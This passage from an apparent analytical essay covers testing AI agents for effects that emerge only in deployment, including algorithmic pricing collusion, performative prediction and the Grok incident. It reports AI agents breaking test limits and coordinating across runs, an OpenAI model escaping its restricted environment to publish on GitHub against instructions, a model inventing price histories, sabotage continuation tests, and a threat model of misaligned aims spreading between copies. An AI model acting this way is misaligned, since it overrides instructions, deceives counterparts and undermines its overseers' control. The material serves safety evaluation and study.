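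*Wired* attributed the errors to old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the software that decides when to search. That seems right, although by then there was also much more coverage to find. Perplexity's spokesman said its system had flagged *Wired*'s question as likely fraud and therefore used less computing power on it.

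An agent's response to a surprising event depends partly on whether it looks anything up, which can vary between attempts. A purchasing agent that doesn't check may deny that a new tariff exists, even if the same model would have accepted it after one search. Testers should introduce each surprise many times, with the search tools the agent will have in real use.

Setting the date alone is fairly easy, but it may not change everything that depends on the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated which year a model treats as the present in two ways. The first was to ask the model for the current year. The second was to give it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and find the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the second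 estimate was on average within about ten months of the end of their training data.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 different years in a model's instructions. The new year changed the model's stated year in 94.6% of cases, but it changed the year implied by the model's choice of verbs in only 1.7%. Retraining on text with altered years moved the year implied by verbs to the target in only one of eight models. So an agent in a test set in 2028 may give the right year while still writing about 2027 as the future. The models were open and mostly small, and the study measured word choice, which may have little to do with how an agent places orders.

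This mismatch also occurs in a model that has been in real use for a year, so a simulated date is a fairly good way to test how an agent copes when its sense of the present is out of date. Invented events are riskier, because a model that suspects an invented tariff is part of a test may not treat it as it would a real one. But Gemini also suspected real news, so a model's suspicion doesn't prove that a scenario is unrealistic.

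Testers can check how much this matters by running the same tasks with real events from before the end of the model's training, real events from after it, and invented future events. If the agent behaves similarly with the later real events and the invented ones, testers have some reason to trust the invented ones. If it treats only the invented ones as fiction, testers can learn little from the results about how it will behave next June. This check covers only the kinds of events that have already happened, and a real future event could be stranger than anything the testers invented.

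Tests have to be harmless and real use doesn't, but researchers writing with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also worry about another difference, which is the signs that a system has been in use for a long time. These signs build up as the effects of deployment spread, so there are few on the first day and none in any test before deployment.

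## Testing for the reactions of other agents

Many of the effects of deploying an agent appear in other companies' software. An agent that sets prices or negotiates often deals with programs that do the same job for someone else, and each side adjusts to the other. How the agent behaves in its second year can therefore depend on which programs it has dealt with and how long they have had to adapt. The best field evidence for this comes from petrol stations, where the software involved predates today's language-model agents.

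### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In 2017, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to petrol stations in Germany. It trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps adjusting based on how well fuel sells at each new price. According to its makers, most stations using it let it run without human intervention. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, which passes it on to apps and websites, so the software can get nearby competitors' prices almost at once.

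Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined how pricing software affected fuel stations' margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price of fuel. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only where they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

Estimates of the rise vary. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, summarized the accepted article under the same title. They put the average rise at about 15%. In two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, they put it at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for those small markets. About a third is a fair reading of the rise in those markets.

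No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in how often it changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil price shocks and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market. An early draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), used three measures and counted about 30%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the definition.

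Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. An ambitious new manager, for example, might buy it and raise margins for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for a decision at headquarters, which depends little on any one station's manager. A brand that promotes the software might change other policies at the same time, but to produce the same result, those changes would have to raise margins only where all the rivals had adopted too, which is harder to explain.

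Both rivals matter, probably because of how quickly they react. Suppose two stations charge €1.80 a litre and one cuts its price by two cents. If the other takes half a day to notice, the cut wins customers in the meantime, but if the other matches it within minutes, the first station sells to the same customers for less. Software that tries price cuts and records the profits will find them unprofitable, but only if its rival always responds quickly. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while their response to price rises did not change. The researchers found no direct evidence that any company had broken the law, and the software could reach this result without an agreement between stations.

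In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. They took this as a sign that the software was learning, since better demand forecasts should have raised margins much sooner. The length of the delay is fairly uncertain because the draft's data ended in December 2018, about a year and a half after most stations adopted. But a vendor that tested its software for six months in a real two-station market would probably have seen normal margins, even if both stations used it.

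### Can a simulation speed up the rivals?

Both rivals in this case are software, so testers could try to simulate two years of pricing in an afternoon by running them against each other on a simulated clock. In economists' best-known simulations of this kind, from 2020, simple learning programs settled on high prices after about a million rounds. German stations change their prices about once an hour, so a million rounds would take them about 114 years, far longer than the two years being tested.

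Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used more modern learning programs and cut the learning time to about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly prices. In 36% of his tests, the programs learned to punish price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. Frick puts the learning time for real stations at a couple of years.

The simulations predicted the right kind of outcome but were wrong about how fast it would happen. Commercial software may learn faster because it starts from a station's past sales, while the simple programs of 2020 started from arbitrary values. The simulated markets were also much simpler than real ones, with two identical firms, steady demand and no new competitors. Anyone who used the 2020 simulations to decide how long to monitor real stations would have concluded that there was nothing to look for.

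Testers also have to choose the rival agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that research on pricing programs almost always gives every firm the same program and usually includes only two firms, although experiments with people show that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms. Real markets contain a mixture of programs, and it matters who supplies them. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines electricity markets in which outside companies write bids for competing firms. Bids from the same provider moved together more than bids from different providers, and the gap widened after a disclosure reform in July 2025. The German study had no data on which product each station had bought, so it remains unclear whether margins rose more where competing stations used the same software.

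The wholesaler in the earlier sections has the same difficulty with its 40 suppliers. Some of them probably use software to write their quotes, and more will next year. Testers should test the purchasing agent against simulated suppliers that run several different models, because it costs little. They can also ask suppliers what software they use, but suppliers can't tell them how it will bid after a year of dealing with this buyer.

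Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing software in simulated scenarios and flag any program that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high. This would catch a program that already follows such a strategy but miss one that will learn it in its second year. An authority would do better to test copies taken from stations where the software has been running for two years.

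### One model in different company

Language-model agents can adjust to each other too. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran side by side for 15 days of real time. Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, shops and a police station. The agents had roles such as engineer, explorer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. They kept a record of events, a diary, and notes on how much they trusted each other. They also received live New York weather and real news.

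The agents governed themselves. Any agent at the town hall could make a proposal, which passed if 70% of the eligible agents present approved. A vote could change the rules, share out resources, punish an agent or delete it permanently. Agents that failed to keep up their resources gradually lost abilities.

Four of the towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth ran on a mixture. All five had the same roles and starting conditions, but they had visibly diverged within the first week, and the results ranged from stable government by discussion to the loss of the whole population. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a single-model town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, and that safety assessments should cover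 the whole group of agents and its surroundings.

That is plausible, since much of what an agent reads in such a town comes from the others. But the study had only one town of each kind. In the ReLiveGym tests, repeated runs of the same setup differed more than models did, and chance could have an even larger effect in a town, because one early vote can change everything after it. Running five towns of each kind would give a much better estimate of how much the other agents mattered. The towns could run at the same time, so the experiment would cost more but take no longer.

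A simulated society also leaves out the people who own the agents. If a supplier's agent keeps losing money, the supplier can change its instructions, replace the model or have a salesperson phone the customer. Nobody outside the simulated town lost money when its agents behaved badly or stepped in to protect a business. The researchers also chose the mixture of models, but the mixture in a real market is unknown and changes whenever a company upgrades its model.

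The agents in the towns also adapted differently from the German pricing software. They gained new notes, relationships and rules, but their models stayed fixed for all 15 days. The petrol stations' software changed its own strategy in response to profits, which a town of fixed models can't reproduce, however long it runs.

### Bad aims that spread between copies

Akkil and colleagues designed their platform so testers can also make one agent malicious and see whether the trouble spreads. Within a single company, the other agents may be copies of the same model, and the company may run thousands at once.

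Developers usually test a model's aims before release and assume that these will stay the same. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model with mostly harmless aims could occasionally adopt a dangerous one in real use, for instance when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. The copy that adopts it might then pass it on through shared code, the web, or memory files that other copies read. A more capable copy might break into the systems that run the others and change their instructions. Long-term aims are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has one also has a reason to recruit help.

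Tests before release could easily miss this. If a model adopts a dangerous aim once in a million tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but once the model handles two million tasks a day, it will happen about twice a day. The model also doesn't need to deceive its testers, because it has nothing to hide during the tests. Mallen therefore expects this danger to arrive before the danger from models that hide bad aims throughout testing.

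Mallen still thinks the danger is low with current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and concealment. The one real case he cites is a milder, related one, in which xAI's chatbot Grok kept calling itself MechaHitler while it was reading posts about itself. Of the developers' safety reports he reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed spread during deployment. It relied largely on the model being bad at planning and carrying out long schemes unnoticed, and Mallen expects this reassurance to stop holding soon.

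A developer's record of running earlier models for months without any such spread proves little if the risk changes over time, as it may here. If a copy with a bad aim acts only when it sees a good opportunity, a record from months with few opportunities shows little about later months with many.

The main objection to Mallen's argument is that selection, which keeps some behaviours and discards others, is much weaker in deployment than in training. In training, developers run a model through a huge number of attempts and adjust its internal settings towards whatever scored well. In deployment those settings usually stay fixed, and only text changes, as copies of the model keep some notes and drop others. If training did not make a model seek power, the weaker pressure on its notes probably won't either. The notes that spread best are also likely to be those that bring quick results, so on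 this view developers should expect shortcuts and sloppy work to spread well before any long-term scheme does.

People who take the danger seriously reply that almost nothing a model does in a training exercise outlasts the exercise, while a deployed agent's project continues next week and later copies will work on it. This makes it more natural for the agent to plan ahead and to influence those copies. Developers may also begin to train models continuously on their daily work, which would bring back much of the stronger selection that happens in training.

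The objection seems right about current agents, whose memories are mostly readable text. It becomes weaker if developers move to memories that people can't read, or to continuous training. It also doesn't cover ordinary bad habits. Suppose the wholesaler gives each product line its own copy of the purchasing agent, with one shared file of notes. The copy that buys cleaning products finds that suppliers lower their prices when it mentions a cheaper quote from a rival, even if the quote doesn't exist, and it saves this as a tip. This is plausible, because Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories in Vending-Bench without anyone suggesting it. Within weeks, every copy could be lying to suppliers, without having any goal beyond lower prices.

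### Test runs that found each other

In the summer of 2026, agents in separate tests cooperated in ways their testers had not planned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across several models, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left. In a similar incident at OpenAI that summer, agents shared their discoveries between separate runs through material online.

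AISI found no resulting harm and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

The incident shows that agents can pass material between runs without anyone building a channel for it. It is weaker evidence that aims can spread, because the later agents already had the same task and may just have picked up something useful. This fits the view that short-term shortcuts spread first.

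Separate test runs may not be independent, since one unusual run can leave material in the outside world that changes the results of many others. Testers who want independent runs have to remove this material between runs or keep the agents off the open internet.

### Continuation tests

Testers can study part of this spread directly with a continuation test, in which they give a fresh copy of a model a prefilled history that has already gone wrong. The history might end soon after an agent has visibly begun to sabotage a research project. The copy may continue the sabotage, ignore it, correct it or report it.

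Researchers at AISI have built a test of this kind for the sabotage of AI research. They record whether the model continues the sabotage, whether its private reasoning matches what it tells the user, and whether it notices that the history is fabricated. Early results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the sabotage.

Testers can use the same method for other channels by putting the bad example in a memory file, a comment in shared code, a message from another agent, a web page, or the summary that a long-running agent writes for itself when its context fills up. Each channel needs its own test because a model may trust its own notes more than a stranger's message. For the wholesaler, testers would put the tip about invented quotes in the shared file and count how many fresh copies follow it.

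A fabricated history can bias a test in either direction. A model whose history shows 50 messages of bad behaviour may continue largely to stay consistent, so this kind of test probably overestimates the effect of a stray note. But models can sometimes recognise a history they didn't write, and if a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, the result will be too low. A real agent trying to recruit others might also write more persuasively than the testers did.

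### When spread grows and when it dies out

A continuation test measures how likely a copy is to pick up a bad habit once it meets one. To see what that means for a whole deployment, testers can borrow a calculation from the study of infectious disease:

spread = contacts per day × transmission chance × days before clean-up

Here, spread is the average number of other copies that one affected copy goes on to affect. A contact is another copy reading something that the affected one wrote. Suppose 30 copies a day read its notes, each has a 2% chance of taking up the habit, and staff remove the notes after three days:

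30 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.8

Each affected copy affects 1.8 others, so a single case leads to about 357 new ones in the tenth round alone. If staff remove the notes after one day, each copy affects only 0.6 others. Each round is then smaller than the one before, and a single case leads to about 1.5 others in total before the habit dies out. The model is equally easy to corrupt in both cases. With these numbers, the rounds shrink only if staff remove the notes in less than 40 hours.

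A small test may not show whether the spread is above or below 1. If two copies out of 100 take up the habit, the true chance of transmission could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 7%. With 90 contacts before clean-up, the spread could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.3. By the rule of three, testers would need about 270 trials with no transmissions to be reasonably confident that the spread is below 1.

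Averages can also hide the worst case. Suppose 99 affected copies each write a note that ten others read, while one edits an instruction file that 10,000 others read. If each reader has a 2% chance of being affected, most of the 99 affect nobody, and the last one affects about 200 copies. From a trial with a handful of agents, developers would probably conclude that the habit doesn't spread. They can reduce this risk without knowing the transmission chance by having a person approve any change to a file that many copies read.

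| Quantity | What a staged test can show | What real use adds |
|---|---|---|
| How often a copy goes wrong by itself | Failures common enough to appear in the tests | Rare failures, and those that only a real task sets off |
| Contacts per day | Which copies are able to read a file | Which ones do read it, including outside agents |
| Transmission chance | How often a fresh copy follows a planted example | Whether real examples are more or less persuasive |
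| Days before clean-up | How fast staff remove a bad note they know about | How long a bad note goes unnoticed |

The wholesaler could measure some of the last column safely. A manager could add a harmless but odd tip to the shared notes, such as asking every supplier for its catalogue number twice, then count how many copies adopt it and time how long staff take to notice. Models may resist harmful tips more than silly ones, so the count would probably overestimate how many copies would adopt a dangerous habit. Staff might also notice a dangerous habit sooner, since they have less reason to react to a silly one.

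Clean-up time runs from when the bad material first appears, which can be long before anyone raises an alarm. AISI stopped all its test runs within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, but the agents had begun acting outside the limits on 25 July. AISI still had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, to remove what they had left there.

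## Testing for the effects of a system's own earlier actions

The material that AISI's agents left on GitHub affected later agents directly. A system's output can also come back to it through people, for example when a forecast changes what they do, a strange remark becomes a news story, or someone builds on a method the system has published. A recording made before the system went live contains none of these effects.

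### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably fail to repay a loan. The bank charges more interest to cover the risk, which raises the repayments and makes the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such predictions *performative* because they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the newest records, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds.

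Hardt gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the longest predicted watch times. Suppose people watch one video for 10 minutes on average when the site makes no forecast, and each minute of forecast adds half a minute to that average. The average is then 10 + 0.5 × the published forecast. Individual viewing times vary around this average with a variance of 1.

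On the old data, the best forecast is 10 minutes, with an average squared error of 1 (the variance). Once the site publishes that forecast, the average rises to 15 and the error becomes 1 + (15 − 10)² = 26. The site retrains on the new data and forecasts 15, which moves the average to 17.5. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20, where the forecast and the average are equal.

If each minute of forecast adds 1.2 minutes of watching, the forecasts never settle, because the gap between forecast and outcome grows by a fifth with each new forecast.

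| Times retrained | Forecast (feedback 0.5) | Real average | Squared error | Forecast (feedback 1.2) | Real average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 10 | 22 | 145 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 22 | 36.4 | 208 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 2.6 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 300 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 1.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 431 |

In practice something would stop the growth, such as the length of the video.

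With feedback of 0.5, the error returns almost to 1 after a few rounds. An engineer who monitors only the error would see a bad start and a full recovery, even though people now watch for twice as long as before. Monitoring accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of change.

The problem is more serious in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the prediction appears correct. Other models predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. If a high predicted risk prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient well, the prediction appears wrong even though it helped. Someone who compared the two models by their accuracy after release might keep the harmful one and drop the useful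 one.

### Where retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues describe the world's response with a *distribution map*, written D(θ). For each model θ, the map gives the distribution of data that people would produce if that model were in use. In the video example, θ is the forecast, and D(θ) is a distribution of viewing times with an average of 10 + 0.5θ.

The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

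PR(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

For the video, this is 1 + (10 − 0.5θ)². An ordinary test before release measures the new model's error on data collected while the old model was in use, so the site could expect an error of 1 and get 26.

A *stable point* is a model that is best for the data it brings about, so retraining gives the same model. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk. Both are 20 in the video example, but they can differ.

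Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a forecast can score better by changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that rate by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% is then stable, because the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of about 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer that keeps whichever version scores best in live use could likewise end up with the version that makes its users more predictable.

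Retraining settles if the data don't react too strongly to the model. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Two other numbers describe the formula that scores errors: γ is the least that it curves, and β is the fastest that its slope can change when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

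ε < γ/β

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1, which is why feedback of 0.5 settles and feedback of 1.2 doesn't.

Settling can still take a long time. With feedback of 0.5, seven retrainings cut the distance to the stable point to less than a hundredth of its initial value. With feedback of 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 retrainings, or more than three and a half years if the site retrains every month. Faster computers would hardly shorten this, because viewers have to react to each version before the site can train the next. A tester could compute the whole sequence in a second, as in the table above, but only after finding out that the feedback is 0.9.

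Some systems have no stable point. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With repeated retraining, the forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app would similarly keep switching its recommendation if it sent every driver to whichever road was clear the day before. Other systems have several stable points, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so two versions that start close together may settle at different ones.

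These results apply only loosely to language-model agents. The guarantee needs a scoring formula that curves upwards everywhere, and the training of a large neural network doesn't have one. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always meets the same response, whenever someone deploys it. The wholesaler's suppliers break this assumption because what they learn between January and June changes how they respond to the agent.

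Hardt allows the response to change over time. If the feedback is weak enough, the starting forecast still stops mattering after repeated retraining, but the forecasts may keep following a moving target and never settle. Hardt also shows that penalising large forecasts can make retraining settle when feedback is strong. With feedback of 1.2 and a penalty that gives the squared forecast the same weight as the squared error, the video forecast settles at 12.5 minutes. People then watch for 25 minutes, so the forecast is useless as an estimate. It could still rank videos correctly, because in Hardt's basic model the penalty scales every forecast by the same factor.

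### Grok and the news about Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published hateful posts on the social network X and called itself MechaHitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the Grok team blamed an update made late on 7 July, which restored outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction from the weekend before that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support.

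The instructions also let Grok pick up bad behaviour from the posts it answered. According to a statement from Grok's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the chatbot had been told to reflect the tone of those posts. As a result, it reinforced whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Testers could have reproduced this by writing a hateful thread and asking the chatbot to reply.

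The second loop depended on publicity. That same week xAI launched Grok 4, a new model that could search the web. In a 15 July statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about the MechaHitler posts. Users then saw the new model repeat the old scandal as a fact about itself.

xAI changed the model's instructions so that it would no longer trust outside sources about its own identity, and told it not to search for them. The explanation comes from xAI alone, but the company published the changes to the instructions, and they fit it. The fix has a cost, because a model that ignores everything written about it will also miss accurate reports of its faults.

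Before 8 July, a tester could have invented a web page that gave Grok an offensive nickname, then asked Grok for its surname to see how it treats gossip about itself. Pairing that page with that question takes some imagination, because asking a chatbot for its surname looks harmless. No tester could have known which remark would go viral, or how high the meme would rank in a search a week later.

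### A contest entry that others built on

The second case involves a contest in which people and AI agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model found an improvement called PowerCool, a new way of shrinking the training adjustments towards the end of a run. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub. The model took an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment and then published an entry on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model after this and other incidents.

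OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. The company Prime Intellect set one of them by running Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The model found the entry, used its method and credited the entry.

This made a comparison between people and AI less clear, because both sides had used an idea from a third company's AI. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. However, the human record is also on OpenAI's list of records that cite the unapproved entry.

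Whether an agent saw such material depended partly on luck. Prime Intellect's agents could read current contest entries, but they didn't reliably check for new ones once a run had started. Opus found one of its most useful methods only because the researchers restarted it after it had stopped working. Two identical agents that start a week apart, or read the contest page on different days, can therefore end up with different results.

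Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later test of 18 models in 153 runs of up to eight days. The researchers cut off internet access because they suspected that earlier agents had relied too much on existing entries to come up with new ideas. Claude Fable 5 got furthest, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the best contest entry stood at 2,600. This is a cleaner test of what each model can do alone, although the models may have learned published methods during training. It doesn't test what happens when agents publish their work and others use it, which is how the contest normally runs.

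A staged version of OpenAI's case could have tested the first step well. The model would get a private instruction to use Slack and a public one to use GitHub, with a fake GitHub to receive the entry. The six later records, however, depended on real contestants. PowerCool was useful, so its adoption did no obvious harm, but closing the entry would have done just as little to recall a faulty method.

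### How well past conversations predict future ones

Both of these cases are unusual, and they are weak evidence of how often a system's own actions change the conditions it works in. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the best test so far of how well past use predicts future use. In this method, an unreleased model writes one new reply in each of many recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI can use these replies to make a forecast and check it after the model's release.

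OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts of how often unwanted behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

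Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of error, the test environment and the use of older conversations. They had GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations from its own release and compared these with what it had actually done there. Because the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the test environment. To measure the effect of using older conversations, they kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from its own release with its replies in conversations from GPT-5.2.

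OpenAI used these comparisons to trace most of its largest errors to the test environment. That is encouraging for testing in advance, because engineers can improve an environment, and OpenAI thinks that will be easier than predicting how users will change. The result also counts against the idea that each new model is deployed into a different world.

How far this extends is less clear. One reason is that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the shift in the data is at most the sensitivity multiplied by the distance between the two models. A small shift could mean that users hardly react to the model, or that the model hardly changed. Someone who wants to replace a chatbot with an agent that sends emails and spends money needs to know which, and can't find out by comparing successive versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not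 evidence about large jumps in what a model can do.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each behaviour would be exactly as common under GPT-5.4 as under GPT-5.2. Across the 20 behaviours they tracked, the simulation did no better overall than this forecast, which did well because many of GPT-5.4's behaviours were the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

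OpenAI also checked the forecasts only from 7 to 21 days after the new model's release. In the trials described earlier, people's feelings about a chatbot were still changing after four weeks. The comparison would miss any change in users that takes months.

Emotional reliance might depend on such changes. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, close to GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The test environment must explain at least part of this threefold gap, since changed conversations alone never caused an error of more than about 2.5 times. The rest could come from users who had grown more dependent, or from another change in the product.

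Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. This is another sign that conditions change while the model stays the same. The researchers can't say why the rate varied, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those months. They think forecasts might improve if they were based only on the most recent conversations.

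In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of a single reply did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so leaving out users' reactions may matter little for ordinary chat. Leaving out reactions should matter more for an agent, because each order the wholesaler's agent places changes what the same supplier will offer next, whereas a bad answer to one ChatGPT user rarely changes what the next user types.

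OpenAI tried the method on agents, using 120,000 sessions between its employees and a coding agent. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with imitated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, which is strong evidence that the imitation was realistic. But Williams and colleagues did not compare the forecast for the next model, GPT-5.5, with how it later behaved in real use, so the test doesn't show whether employees and their code had changed in response to the new agent. A company's own programmers are also much easier to record than 40 suppliers.

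### Detecting feedback with small random changes

A developer can measure feedback directly once a system is live. If the video site's forecast error jumps from 1 to 26, the developer can't tell from the error alone whether the cause was the site's own forecast or an outside event, such as a school holiday. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a small random amount to each published forecast and checking whether the next forecast moves with it. The random amount is unrelated to holidays or video quality, so it can affect the next forecast only by affecting the world.

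Suppose the site adds a random amount to its forecast for each video, and viewers' responses affect the next forecast. If adding 6 seconds to a forecast raises the next one by 3 seconds on average, the feedback is 0.5.

The site needs many videos to see this. When the simplest version of the method applies, the uncertainty (standard error) of the estimate is roughly

natural variation ÷ (size of the random changes × √number of videos)

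If the next forecasts vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of about a minute, and the random changes have a standard deviation of about 0.1 minutes, 10,000 videos give a standard error of 0.1. The site would estimate the feedback to be between 0.3 and 0.7. Random changes half as large would need four times as many videos for the same precision. Larger changes would give a quicker answer but worse forecasts. Wager and colleagues could reduce the natural variation by first predicting tomorrow's forecast from today's, and they tried the method on a live search engine.

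Hardt offers a method that takes less extra work for a developer that retrains anyway. In the video example, the first three forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5. Dividing the second change (2.5) by the first (5) gives the feedback, 0.5. The site can then calculate the stable point, 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, and go straight to it. The same division gives the feedback when forecasts grow without limit: 10, 22 and 36.4 give 14.4/12 = 1.2. But the method assumes that nothing else changed between rounds. If a holiday fell in the second round, the result would be wrong with no sign of the error. The random changes are safer because the holiday affects videos with higher and lower random amounts alike.

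A developer can also look for feedback before it has a model to release. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, suggest assigning predictions to people at random and comparing the groups' outcomes. If a bank labels loan applicants "safe" or "risky" by coin toss, treats them accordingly, and the "risky" group defaults more often, the label itself affects defaults.

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the smallest number of people needed to detect a difference between two groups. If the outcome occurs in 50% of one group and 60% of the other, the formula gives about 190 people per group. If the second figure is 51%, it gives about 19,200. These samples are too small for a reliable test. With 190 people per group, a real ten-point difference would pass the usual significance test only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 385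 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". A test that finds no significant difference means only that any feedback is probably too small for the test to detect.

Sometimes it isn't acceptable to randomize predictions for even a small sample. A hospital can't randomly tell doctors that patients are dying, and the bank would have to make some bad loans and refuse some good customers. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a label helps half the applicants and harms the other half, the effects could cancel out in the average.

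Many of an agent's outputs, such as emails, aren't numbers that can be shifted slightly, so the random change would usually be to a decision. The wholesaler could pick 20 of its 40 suppliers at random, have the agent occasionally refuse their second offers, and compare what the two groups charge after five months. Suppose suppliers' second offers normally differ from one another by about 5% of the price. With 20 suppliers in each group, the wholesaler would have a good chance of noticing a difference of 4 or 5% between the groups, but would probably miss one of 2%.

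The wholesaler could get about 1,000 results in six months, instead of 40, by randomising every quote. But suppliers remember earlier deals. A refusal in March may affect prices until June, so the results from one supplier would not be independent. The random refusals would also make the agent harder to exploit. This might save the wholesaler money, but the test would then measure how suppliers treat an unpredictable agent instead of the original one.

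All of these methods must run long enough for the world to respond, so a one-month test with random refusals will not detect feedback from suppliers that review their prices every quarter.

Comparing groups of users works only if the system's earlier actions have not reached one of the groups. Every copy of Grok 4 could find the same meme, so comparing two random groups of its users would have shown no difference between them. When a system's output becomes public, a developer can instead record what it publishes and search the pages it later reads for the system's name, phrases or code. xAI might have found the surname problem within days by reading a sample of the searches that returned pages about Grok.

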